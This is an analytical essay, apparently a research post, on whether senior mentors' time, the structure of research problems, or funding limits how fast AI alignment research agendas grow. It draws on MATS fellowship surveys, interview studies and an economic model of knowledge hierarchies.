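# Do senior mentors limit how fast alignment research agendas grow?

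## How people learn alignment research, and what it means for mentors to be the limit

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Most of the work belongs to research agendas, which are lines of research that each have a central question, their own methods and a few people who lead them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, want a systematic theory of how the inner workings of a neural network produce its behaviour, and they recruit people with strong mathematics. Other researchers run experiments on scheming, meaning the ways a model might deceive or game the people who oversee it. Both agendas appear in *Autumn 2026*, a list of projects open to newcomers at MATS, a large training programme in the field. A newcomer trained for one of them would probably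 have a lot to relearn before joining the other.

An agenda grows when more people do useful work on its question. Many agendas depend on one or two senior people, and newcomers mostly learn the work under such a person, so the seniors' hours may limit how fast an agenda grows. Funders could waste a good deal of money by misjudging this. Paying for more juniors without finding anyone to supervise them will achieve little if senior time is the limit, and a drive to recruit mentors will mostly produce mentors with unfilled places if it isn't.

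Papers and courses teach methods well enough, but they are much worse at teaching research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and when to stop. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues include in taste the choice of questions and hypotheses, the choice of assumptions to test, and the decision to drop a line of work. Published papers mostly show the choices that worked out. A beginner working alone may need months to find out that a question is bad, while an experienced researcher might spot the problem in one conversation. A young agenda also has no textbook, and much of what its leaders know about dead ends is unwritten.

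Neel Nanda, who has supervised many newcomers to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), argues in *How I Think About My Research Process* that people learn research judgment best by trying things, making predictions and seeing which come true. A mentor speeds this up by supplying answers to learn from, but this argument doesn't imply that nobody can learn without one.

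A mentor is a researcher who supervises juniors and has enough experience to choose problems for them and judge their work. A junior is a researcher who still needs regular supervision; programmes usually call juniors "fellows" or "scholars". Fellowships match many juniors with mentors, last several months, and pay for the juniors' stay. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to finish such programmes in 2026.

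### A fellowship cohort, step by step

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is an independent non-profit in Berkeley and London. It has 631 alumni and is moving to three cohorts a year.

MATS chooses a cohort's mentors first, and they apply much as juniors do. In the summer of 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Rocket and colleagues report that, for the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's executives asked how far each agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much the person had mentored before. They also asked what the mentor would do otherwise, since someone with a steady supply of PhD students gains little from MATS. The programme took about 60 juniors into a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so the executives worried that too many mentors of one style would skew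 the whole field.

Each mentor or group of mentors then leads a stream, made up of the mentors and the juniors they supervise. In that winter's cohort, mentors set the maximum number of juniors they would take, and MATS allotted places up to those caps, though not equally. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first junior might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

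For the cohort that starts in January 2027, junior researchers first submit a general application to MATS and take its tests, which on the empirical track cover research taste and technical skill. Those who pass can apply to as many mentors' streams as they like, which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares to applying to PhD supervisors. The mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set them a trial task, and rank them. A matching process combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings and gives each successful applicant a single offer. Between 4 and 7% of applicants are accepted. Some mentors want to see candidates work before choosing. In winter 2023–24, Nanda gave 30 candidates about a month of remote training and kept 10, mainly based on a research sprint they did in pairs.

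The main phase lasts twelve weeks, full time. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200, houses and feeds the fellows, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, though at ARC two or three hours is not unusual, and they exchange messages between meetings. Streams differ a lot in how projects get chosen. Anthropic's mentors, who share one stream, pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude and two half-hour meetings a week, but no help with debugging code. In one university group, a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student also advises the fellow every week, so the senior mentor already provides only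 part of the supervision.

Fellows also meet with a research manager, who tracks their progress and removes obstacles but doesn't set the research direction. Ethan Perez, then a MATS mentor, tried this with the staff in autumn 2023. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's juniors, asked what was holding the project up, and sent Perez a digest. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins. This is one mentor's impression, but it suggests that someone other than a mentor could do some of a mentor's weekly work.

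Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. They can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of those who apply get in. Selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the earlier assignments (MATS, 2026). A mentor who accepts a junior for twelve weeks may therefore still be advising that person more than a year later, though less often.

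Other routes divide the work differently. On a safety team at an AI company, the junior is an employee, and a manager supervises them as part of the job. A PhD student has one main supervisor for several years and must also meet the university's requirements for the degree. SPAR, a remote part-time programme, lets people do a supervised project alongside study or a job, with less contact with their mentor. MATS recommends both SPAR and a degree under a strong supervisor as preparation for its own programme, so one person may draw on the time of several mentors in turn.

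### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Senior researchers don't all do the same job for an agenda. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a pen name), Jones and colleagues sorted people in the field into three kinds, after 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations in early 2024.

- **Connectors** start agendas. They join theory to experiment and choose what to test by their own high-level ideas. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are among the examples given.
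- **Iterators** run experiments in quick succession, learn from each result and decide the next step. Perez and Nanda belong here.
- **Amplifiers** manage people and projects and communicate well. They know enough of the research to be useful in it, but others usually supply the ideas.

These types are loose and blur with experience, but they help identify what an agenda might lack. According to yams and colleagues, most small organisations in the field formed around one Connector's vision, so they want Iterators to carry it out and have little use for a second Connector. Someone with proven technical ability can also become an Iterator fairly quickly, given a problem and some colleagues. Amplifiers can come from outside the field. Connectors take years to develop, show little output along the way, and learn best by talking with established researchers, who are short of time.

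Mentors can be Connectors or Iterators. Perez and Nanda, for example, are Iterators, and both have supervised MATS streams. An agenda could therefore have several people able to guide a junior researcher through experiments and still depend on one person to decide which experiments are worth running. A follow-up for MATS, based on 23 interviews in late 2025, suggests that depending on one person for those decisions may come to matter more. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work.

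### A test for the binding constraint

Mentors limit an agenda's growth if a little more mentoring, with nothing else changed, would make it grow faster. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial one that mentors are busy.

Economists call this a binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco argued that governments of poor countries should stop working through long lists of reforms and look for the most binding constraint on growth. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, define it as the obstacle whose removal would yield the most growth, and they stress that nobody can identify it by looking at one input alone. In their example, Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970 but its income per head stagnated, while Thailand expanded schooling less and its income boomed. Education is valuable in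 both countries, but something else was probably limiting growth in Ghana.

For a research agenda, the binding constraint is the input of which a little more would raise growth, while more of the other inputs alone would not. A crude model makes this concrete. Let *M* be the number of juniors the mentors say they can take, *F* the number of places with funding, and *A* the number of applicants good enough to take one. Then

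juniors placed = min(*M*, *F*, *A*)

and the smallest of the three numbers binds. If mentors bind, they are at the number of juniors they say they can take while money and good applicants stand unused. If money binds, mentors have room that goes unfilled.

Suppose an agenda has two mentors who can each supervise three juniors, funding for four juniors, and fifty good applicants. Four juniors start work. Money is the limit, so a third mentor would not add any juniors. If a funder then raises the budget to cover ten juniors, two more can start, but the money for the other four goes unspent because both mentors are full. Mentors are now the limit. A third mentor who could supervise three juniors would bring the total to nine, and a fourth would add only one more because the budget covers ten.

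In every one of these cases, at least forty good applicants go without a place. We therefore can't tell from a long queue of talented people whether mentors or money is the limit, though people often cite such queues as a sign of one or the other. We can tell by checking whether mentors are at their caps and whether money is left over.

Rocket and colleagues write that a shortage of funds kept MATS from admitting as many juniors to its winter 2023–24 cohort as its mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let MATS take about 18 more people, in a cohort of 63. By the test above, money was the limit that winter, at least in streams below their caps. Rocket and colleagues also name mentor time as a bottleneck, and quote an earlier MATS statement that it was the limiting one. Both can be true, because one stream may be full while another has room, and a grant can change what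 limits each of them within a year.

The model is too simple because it treats mentors' caps and the number of good applicants as fixed. In the same cohort, 95% of mentors said that time for one more junior would have come out of their own projects. A cap therefore partly reflects how much a mentor values that other work, and a budget that pays for a research manager might raise the cap. The number of good applicants also depends on mentors' time, because a mentor with little time can only take on people who need little help. The test is therefore trustworthy for small changes but less so for large ones.

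Another problem with the formula is that it counts juniors, and an agenda can gain juniors without making progress on its question. If the work does not divide into separate projects, or only the senior can tell whether a result is right, a fifth or sixth junior may add very little, even if they have funding and a mentor.

This leaves three possible explanations for which agendas grow. The first is mentors' time, because juniors need experienced supervision and few people can give it. The second is the structure of the problem, because only some agendas break up into projects that many people can do and check without the senior researcher. The third is money and selection, because funders, programmes and employers determine how many juniors and would-be mentors get a place.

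## The case that mentors' time is the limit

People who believe that mentors' time limits alignment research usually reason in four steps:

1. Good judgment about research is largely tacit, which means that people who have it can't fully write it down.
2. Juniors pick it up by working closely with someone who has it.
3. Few people in alignment have it.
4. Each of those people can take on only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse.

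The number of juniors the field can train at once is limited to the number of senior mentors times the few juniors each can take. More money or more applicants would do little to raise that limit for some years.

### Why juniors might need a mentor

The people yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 often described skills that are hard to write down. Experienced Iterators often work by intuition. They can predict how an experiment will turn out and act on the result without first formalizing their reasoning. Connectors seem to need other people even more, since interviewees repeatedly said that Connectors don't fully develop their skills through reading and experiments alone.

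After its later interviews, MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate, and the most elusive. The same study uses the word "tacit" only for knowledge of how governments work, which people apparently have to learn on the job. So the claim that research taste is tacit is partly an inference, though a natural one.

Some evidence comes from juniors themselves. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 38% told Rocket and colleagues that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers. Juniors also rated their own research taste at the start and end of the programme, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points. On this scale, 5 meant noticing when they were stuck without necessarily finding a better direction, and 8 meant usually finding and pursuing good directions alone. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much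 of the rise came from the mentor rather than from ten weeks of full-time practice.

The juniors' comments are mixed. One wrote that the mentor's advice on directions was consistently good and that working alone would have produced far less valuable research. Another's mentor knew the project only in outline, but the junior got enough guidance from a fellow junior and a research manager. If the second case is common, juniors need guidance from people with good judgment, but may not need much of it from a senior.

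yams and colleagues write that ten weeks is too short to build most of the skills the field needs, so MATS gains more by choosing people who are already 90% of the way there. On this account, mentors do more selecting than teaching, but selecting also takes up their time.

### How the claim arose

An early version of this case comes from effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good that supplied many of alignment's early recruits and much of its money. *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards* (Raemon, 2021) described three kinds of people the movement lacked: mentors, who teach skills and context; managers, who work out what needs doing and who should do it; and "wizards", respected people who encourage others to be more ambitious. Raemon guessed that management was the scarcest, with mentorship a close second. The best mentors were busy and already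 mentoring, so the only way to get more was to train people slowly. One reader partly disagreed, saying that plenty of people mentor well while a programme supports them but stop when it ends, so the shortage might be in matching mentors with mentees.

MATS began later the same year with a trial that shows how much can depend on one senior mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the trial, and Evan Hubinger did all the mentoring. Participants worked ten hours a week for six weeks. They went through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended a piece of earlier research that he had picked. He then judged this work to decide who would go on to two months of research on problems from his own list. The organisers already planned to find more mentors.

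In its 2022 announcement of the second round, SERI stated that mentor time was the limiting constraint, a statement Rocket and colleagues later quoted. The organisers therefore preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, who would waste a mentor's time, and they let mentors leave whenever they liked. They also thought that working one to one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that many people would do worse with reading alone. They offered no data for these views, understandably, since they had run one small trial. The same people later built the largest training programme in the field and ran most of the studies that now support these beliefs.

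### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence is MATS's late-2025 interview study. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. He spoke mainly to team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers, from organisations including AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the material concerns technical work. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he doesn't say how many interviewees held each opinion.

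He found that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, even when there is money to hire more, and an organisation that grows too fast may overload the seniors it has. (Some large organisations had room to grow and were held back by internal limits on headcount instead.)

Organisations respond by becoming extremely selective. With no time to train anyone, they look for people who need little supervision from the first day, preferably researchers who can set an agenda. They also need to avoid bad hires, so they rely most on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. Praise from professors counts for little, because professors praise everyone. Fellowships help because they let employers watch a candidate for months, though some interviewees thought three months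 was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

A shortage of mentors could prolong itself. If organisations respond by hiring only people who can already work alone, fewer juniors get the experience they need to become supervisors. The interviews don't show that this is happening, but it would explain how the shortage could persist alongside so many applicants.

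Employers might turn away good juniors even if they had supervisors to spare. A reader's comment under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* points out that an organisation with 300 to 500 applicants for a post can simply take the best one. Giving the organisation another supervisor would help distinguish the two explanations. It should then open more junior posts if supervision was the limit, but not if it only ever had one post to fill.

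### Do organisations lack judgment or management?

In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues checked the "oft-repeated claim" that a shortage of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations that wanted more leadership, and even there people skills often mattered more than high-level insight. Small organisations were generally short of money rather than ideas. Organisations began to need Amplifiers at around 20 staff.

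This matters for the first step of the argument because a shortage of managers would also limit growth, but would have little to do with tacit research judgment. It should also be easier to fix, since organisations can often hire Amplifiers from outside the field.

Anthropic's interpretability team is a partial counterexample. In an April 2024 update, quoted in a comment on the study, the team called managers its most important hire and expected management capacity to limit its growth. It was struggling to fill the role because it wanted someone with research or engineering experience, skill with people, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. In reply, one of the study's authors estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and predicted that Anthropic would loosen its requirements if the shortage became severe. Other organisations, including Google DeepMind, had already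 split the job between people managers and research leads.

The two MATS studies agree that senior staff are scarce, but in 2024 the shortage was often of managers, and in 2025 it was of people who could both supervise and mentor. The field may have changed between the studies, or interviewees in 2025 may have used "senior" to cover both skills without being asked to separate them. When a commenter asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up, MATS replied that it had not formally done so.

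A third source, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material in April 2026 and concluded that technical research had plenty of juniors and too few seniors to mentor them. Its main evidence for this is the 2025 MATS study, so it adds less independent support than it appears to. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that most of the post outside the section on grantmaking leans heavily on MATS and on Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders. Kidd also managed or guided both interview studies and the 2023–24 retrospective, and commented on a draft of the review. These four sources are therefore closer to one well-informed opinion than to four separate ones, though none of this suggests that anyone got the facts wrong.

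The review also cites as confirmation research by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers say they struggle to find people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. This fits the view that mentors are scarce, but employers in most fields would like staff who need no training. The evidence would be stronger if the managers had said they would hire juniors if they had someone to supervise them.

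### What an extra junior costs a mentor

Employers can only describe the shortage from outside, but mentors can report what they give up to supervise juniors. In Rocket and colleagues' survey of winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said one more junior would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other juniors (mentors could evidently give both answers). Asked separately about mentoring as a whole, 74% said it took time from the same projects they pursue outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no room for during the programme. The cohort had 23 mentors, so 5% is about one person.

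These answers make it hard to believe that seniors have much idle time, but they give weaker support to the claim that supervision gets worse as juniors are added. Only a fifth of mentors expected one more junior to take anything away from the others, so most would apparently have done less research rather than give their other juniors less time. Most had also asked for more juniors than MATS could fund, so they had considered what they would give up and accepted it. Rocket and colleagues concluded that most mentors could probably still take an extra junior without giving each one less time, although some had reached their caps and two had exceeded them.

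The research time a mentor gives up isn't a fixed cap on an agenda's growth, because the junior's project may advance the agenda by more than that time would have. But if a mentor gives up a day a week and the junior adds less than that day would have, the agenda has one more researcher and makes slower progress. The survey doesn't show which outcome is more common, though it is discouraging that many fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who hoped for too much from ten weeks.

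Some of the gain may also come later. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reported that mentoring in the previous cohort had led to a researcher being hired for her agenda. A survey taken at the end of a fellowship would miss most of what such a researcher goes on to do.

### Would better pay produce more mentors?

When an employer says that senior people are scarce, they may be scarce only at the salary on offer. According to BlueDot, the organisations it spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the pay of large technology companies. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* was prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and reliable). It says that investors and large foundations attract senior staff with several years of job security, real power over decisions and competitive pay, but that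 the organisations they fund often can't offer these things. If better terms would bring in good supervisors, then the real limit is money, and the shortage of mentors is a result of it.

How much money can ease the shortage probably depends on which skill is missing. Money could bring in Amplifiers fairly soon, but yams and colleagues report that Iterators from outside may need six months or more of further training, and that hiring a ready-made Connector from outside is nearly impossible. A higher salary can also move a mentor from one alignment organisation to another, which helps one agenda but sets back another. Higher pay would increase the total amount of mentoring only if it drew in experienced people who now do something else, or persuaded senior researchers in the field to spend less time on their own research and more on mentoring.

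The cost of that swap can be roughly estimated. From mentors' answers about the value of research managers, Rocket and colleagues estimated that the average mentor who had gained productive hours valued them at $690 each. At two hours a week for ten weeks, supervising one junior would cost $13,800 of a mentor's time, slightly more than the $12,000 stipend a junior would earn over the same period at $30 an hour. The $690 figure comes from a handful of hypothetical answers, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Still, it suggests that mentoring has a high, though limited, cost that programme budgets may not show.

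Universities are some evidence against the view that tacit knowledge makes a shortage of mentors inevitable. *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, a short question on a forum for effective altruists, asks why mentorship is so scarce in that movement when so much money is going into building the movement up, while graduate schools that are about as selective offer more mentorship. Judgment in chemistry is presumably tacit too, yet chemistry departments train many people.

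Part of the answer may be that supervision is a normal part of a professor's job, whereas many alignment mentors fit it around another job. If so, the shortage is partly a result of how employers arrange the work. Another part is surely that the field is young. If a field doubles in size every two years and nobody leaves, half its members always have less than two years' experience. Few of these newcomers will be ready to mentor others, whatever they are paid.

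### What should happen when an agenda gains a mentor

If mentors' time is the limit, adding a mentor to an agenda should make it grow, whether the work is mathematical or experimental and whether or not funders favor it. If the limit is instead the structure of the problem, a new mentor should help only where the work divides easily. If money is the limit, the new mentor should have unfilled places.

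The boldest version of this prediction is in the comments under yams and colleagues' study. A reader suggested that once a hundred people work on interpretability, they will have found most of the easy results. One of the authors replied that the interviewees worked on many different agendas, and that each could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if not for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. The author was extrapolating from what leaders said they wanted, and was estimating how many people an agenda could employ, which is easier than estimating how much the hundredth would add.

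MATS's mentor numbers and funding both rose several times over within about a year, so we can't tell from the programme's early growth whether a shortage of mentors or of money had been holding it back. Hubinger was the only mentor in the trial. SERI listed six mentors for the summer of 2022 and 17 for the following winter. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, first recommended $195,000 for the programme, then just over $1 million for the second cohort alone.

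A better case comes from AI governance, the study of the laws and institutions that might control AI. In a discussion under Rocket and colleagues' retrospective, a reader urged MATS to shift heavily towards governance. MATS replied that it was considering a larger shift but that "available mentors are clearly a limiting constraint". It had approached seven governance researchers for the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. For the following year it approached 25, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven more people. It had four confirmed governance mentors for the summer of 2024. MATS also said it had enough money for that summer's plans.

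That nearly meets the test for a binding constraint, because the programme wanted to grow in this area and had money but couldn't find the mentors. However, MATS thought governance researchers were hard to recruit partly because other fellowships were already making good use of them, and partly because some might not want to associate with a programme so closely tied to the Berkeley alignment community. Mentors were therefore the limit for MATS, but a mentor recruited from another fellowship would have added little to governance research as a whole.

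The prediction is hard to test on alignment agendas for the same reason. Seniors, juniors and funders all tend to choose agendas that look promising, so an agenda that gains a mentor would often have grown anyway. The most informative cases would be agendas that gained or lost a mentor for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a family move, while their funding stayed the same.

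## The case that the structure of the problem decides

A new mentor helps an agenda grow only if the mentor's juniors have something useful to do. On the rival view, that depends mostly on whether juniors can do and check the work without an overall understanding of the agenda, which only one or two people may have.

Suppose one agenda is to find out when AI models deceive their users. One junior can test a coding assistant while another tests a model that answers customers' emails. Neither has to wait for the other, and anyone can rerun the tests. Suppose another agenda is to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to have a goal. A junior can prove a theorem about a proposed definition, and a colleague can check the proof, but they may still need the senior to judge whether the definition was worth proving things about. If the senior later changes the definition, much of that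 work may be wasted.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for mathematical work on alignment, makes a version of this argument in *A note about differential technological development*. The note criticises researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more, and is not about mentors. Soares objects that such work brings forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, leaving less of the calendar time that some alignment research needs.

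He illustrates this with an invented example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away and some work brings it forward by two years, nobody will finish the long pieces in time, even if that work also completes the other 900 person-years.

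The numbers also imply a limit on useful growth. With one person on each of the long pieces and 36 people on the short ones, a field of 40 would finish everything in 25 years, and a field of 4,000 would take just as long.

Soares's rule of thumb is that research close to the behaviour of existing systems is easy to divide among many people, because they can all make observations at once, while research that needs a good theoretical framework is hard to divide. His clearest example of divisible work is a future in which researchers have built an AI system they can partly understand, and a large number of people study what it is thinking. He illustrates the other kind with the history of mathematics and physics, where, in his reading, a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation that has learned the techniques, but is young enough to see the problem afresh, then finds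 better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that any number of people could get through them in five years.

He picked these examples to make a point, and readers raised objections in the comments. One noted that the examples all come from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually hard to divide, whereas engineering can put new people to work quickly, as it does in wartime. The same reader thought that we often can't tell which slow work matters most until we have results from work that many people can do at once. Another pointed out that interpretability looks divisible but has slow steps of its own, such as finding out how to interpret transformers (the networks behind today's language models) at all.

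The most important objection is that the argument depends on what counts as success. One reader found it persuasive if alignment requires a complete theory, but less so if rough practical know-how is good enough for the next generation of AI systems and those systems can help align the generation after that. People who disagree about this will also disagree about which agendas can usefully grow. Someone who expects know-how to be enough can give a hundred people useful experiments now, but someone who thinks a complete theory is necessary may expect most of those experiments to be irrelevant.

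### Agendas without shared concepts

One commenter replied to the engineering objection that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. That may make some agendas hard for newcomers to join at all. Once someone invents a framework, in the commenter's view, the field could put an enormous number of engineers to work in parallel on implementing it, making small improvements and meeting established metrics.

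When an agenda has shared concepts, a junior can read what the problem is and what would count as progress. When it doesn't, the junior has to learn the concepts from the person still inventing them, and they may change from month to month. Hiring more juniors doesn't help much with this. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of economic research on how firms organise what their staff know, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) make the same point about factories, that if one worker doesn't know how to program a robot, ten similar workers will fail too.

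### How many juniors one senior can carry

The survey builds on Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), on how a firm should divide up knowledge when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Garicano's answer is a pyramid in which workers at the bottom learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who can solve rarer ones. Because the specialists spend no time on common problems, a few of them can support many workers.

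A manager's time limits the size of the team. In the simplest version, the manager has one unit of time and *n* workers, each of whom meets one problem. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve it with probability *F*(*z*) and otherwise asks for help, which takes *h* units of the manager's time, even if the manager turns out not to know the answer. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write this as

1 ≥ *h* · *n* · (1 − *F*(*z*))

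We can adapt this to a research agenda. Suppose that a senior has *H* hours a week for supervision and that each junior meets *q* hard questions a week. A share *s* of those questions needs the senior, and each one takes *h* hours of the senior's time. The senior can then carry

*n* = *H* / (*q* *s* *h*)

juniors. The limit on the expert's time, the cost of each request and the idea that people pass up only what they can't solve are all Garicano's. The adaptation counts time in hours, lets each junior have several questions a week, and puts *s* in place of 1 − *F*(*z*). In Garicano's model, how often workers need help depends on what they have learned. In a research agenda, it also depends on how many questions anyone could answer without the whole picture.

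Suppose a senior has 8 hours a week for mentoring, and each junior meets 4 hard questions a week that take half an hour each to discuss. If every question needs the senior, each junior takes two hours a week and the senior can carry 4. If only a quarter of the questions do, each junior takes half an hour and the senior can carry 16. ARC's fellows often get two or three hours a week with their mentors. They may be working on something with a high *s*, where a large share of questions need the senior, but they would also get that much time if their mentors were just generous with it.

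The formula may also explain why employers are so selective. A senior can mentor twice as many juniors if each one needs help half as often.

Whether juniors can check their own results matters a lot. In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it, but a junior researcher may have a wrong answer and not notice. If only the senior can spot the mistake, the senior has to check every answer, including the right ones, and *s* stays near 1 however good the junior is. In an agenda where juniors can catch most mistakes by rerunning an experiment, they need to bring far fewer answers to the senior.

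The model also fits research less well because someone further up a firm's pyramid can usually solve the problem, while in research there may be nobody who can, and a question that should have taken half an hour may take half a year. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite some evidence for the model from another profession, a study of American law firms which found that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, as the theory predicts. But for most questions a junior lawyer asks, some partner probably knows the answer. The formula is therefore better for seeing how a senior's hours and an agenda's structure trade off than for predicting how many juniors a particular senior can take.

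### A shortage of mentors as a symptom

Suppose an agenda has one senior, funding for 16 juniors and plenty of good applicants, and every hard question needs the senior. The senior can supervise only four juniors, so 12 funded places stay empty. By the test for a binding constraint, mentors are the limit, and the senior would truthfully tell an interviewer that the agenda needed more people like them. But if only a quarter of the questions needed a senior, the same person could supervise all 16 juniors.

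The shortage of mentors in this example is real, and the structure of the problem causes it. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and interviews with employers can't easily separate them, because employers whose agenda is hard to divide into separate tasks will report a shortage of senior researchers.

The explanations suggest different remedies. To fill the 12 empty places, the agenda could find three more seniors like the first, or change the work so that juniors can settle three out of four questions without a senior. Both have the same effect in the formula, so the choice depends on which takes fewer resources and whether the second is possible.

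A third remedy, based on Garicano's pyramid, is to put a layer of less experienced mentors between the senior and the juniors. Suppose four of them, with 8 hours a week each, hear every question first and can settle three quarters. The 16 juniors' 64 questions a week would then fill all 32 of the middle mentors' hours, and the 16 questions they pass on would fill the senior's 8. Five seniors could support 20 juniors, so the middle layer is less efficient per person, but middle mentors should be much easier to find than seniors. The postdocs and PhD students who advise fellows in one of MATS's university streams may already be doing something like this.

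The middle layer helps only if its members can answer questions without understanding the whole problem. If the senior mentor still has to settle every question, the layer only adds another meeting.

### Are three-month projects shallow because the problems are hard?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argues that many agendas could make good use of more people. His examples include interpretability, AI control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge). He is answering the objection that the field has too few good ideas to employ many more researchers. If ideas really are scarce, he would fund contests and incubators to produce more, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. Kidd warns that the post contains hot takes with less support than he would like, and that he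 has a conflict of interest as the founder of a training organisation. He doesn't estimate how many people any of these agendas could take.

In the comments, a MATS mentor was less impressed by newcomers' work. After walking around the latest cohort's poster session, the mentor thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly "shallow" investigations. Few seemed even to be heading towards deep scientific work, though the mentor conceded that such work is hard to complete in three months. The mentor named one exception, a fellow whose work was deep and rigorous but, in the mentor's view, rested on wrong assumptions.

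This was a quick look by one person who especially values research on how intelligence works. Someone who values careful measurement might have seen many good projects in the same room. Still, the complaint is what we would expect if deep questions don't divide into projects of a few months. A fixed-length programme can only run projects that fit its schedule, so the agendas that supply those projects will grow fastest inside it.

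The mentor also blamed career incentives. Even when mentors want juniors to spend their time thinking carefully, juniors gain most from projects whose results outsiders can easily see and judge. Another commenter suspected that competition for extension funding kept fellows from discussing strategy. A third, who had no PhD and couldn't code, had looked for a mentor who would leave room for simply thinking about intelligence, but found that most mentors wanted to test specific hypotheses.

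If careers are the main cause, the problem may be harder to divide than it seems. A junior who needs something to show an employer can always carve a small experiment out of a large question. An agenda could appear to grow by accumulating such experiments without making progress on the large question.

As an alternative, the mentor had begun choosing juniors who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything. If these juniors do deep work, rewards were probably a large part of the trouble, but it may take years to find out. The mentor had spent three months in 2017 doing much the same as an intern with Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, and produced a few blog posts. The mentor thinks the time led to deeper thinking later, but finds it hard to say how much it contributed.

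In a comment from before the summer 2023 cohort, Kidd wrote that MATS had been trying to "parallelize the field" as much as was prudent with the mentors and juniors available. He added that careful serial research would make more sense if there were more time before advanced AI. Soares also expects little time but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the work many people can do at once isn't the bottleneck in alignment. They seem to agree that some research has to be done step by step and some can be divided, but they disagree about how much the divisible kind can achieve alone.

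### Can a senior change the structure?

Seniors partly determine how structured a problem is. A senior who writes down the open problems, the standard methods and the known dead ends lowers *s*, because juniors can look up things they used to ask about. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote that "direction substitutes for education", meaning that people who haven't learned something can still act on instructions from someone who has. A written guide does the reverse, since juniors who have studied it need less direction.

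Writing a guide might make up for the lost supervision quite soon. If the senior with 8 hours a week takes no juniors for ten weeks and spends the 80 hours writing, the agenda loses 40 weeks of junior work, because the senior would have had four juniors. If the guide then lets juniors settle half their questions alone, the senior can supervise eight, and the four extra juniors make up the loss in another ten weeks. Juniors whom the senior never meets can use the guide too.

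In Garicano's model, workers should learn to solve a problem only if it comes up often enough to justify the effort of learning. By the same rule, the senior should write up the questions that juniors ask every week and leave the rare ones for meetings.

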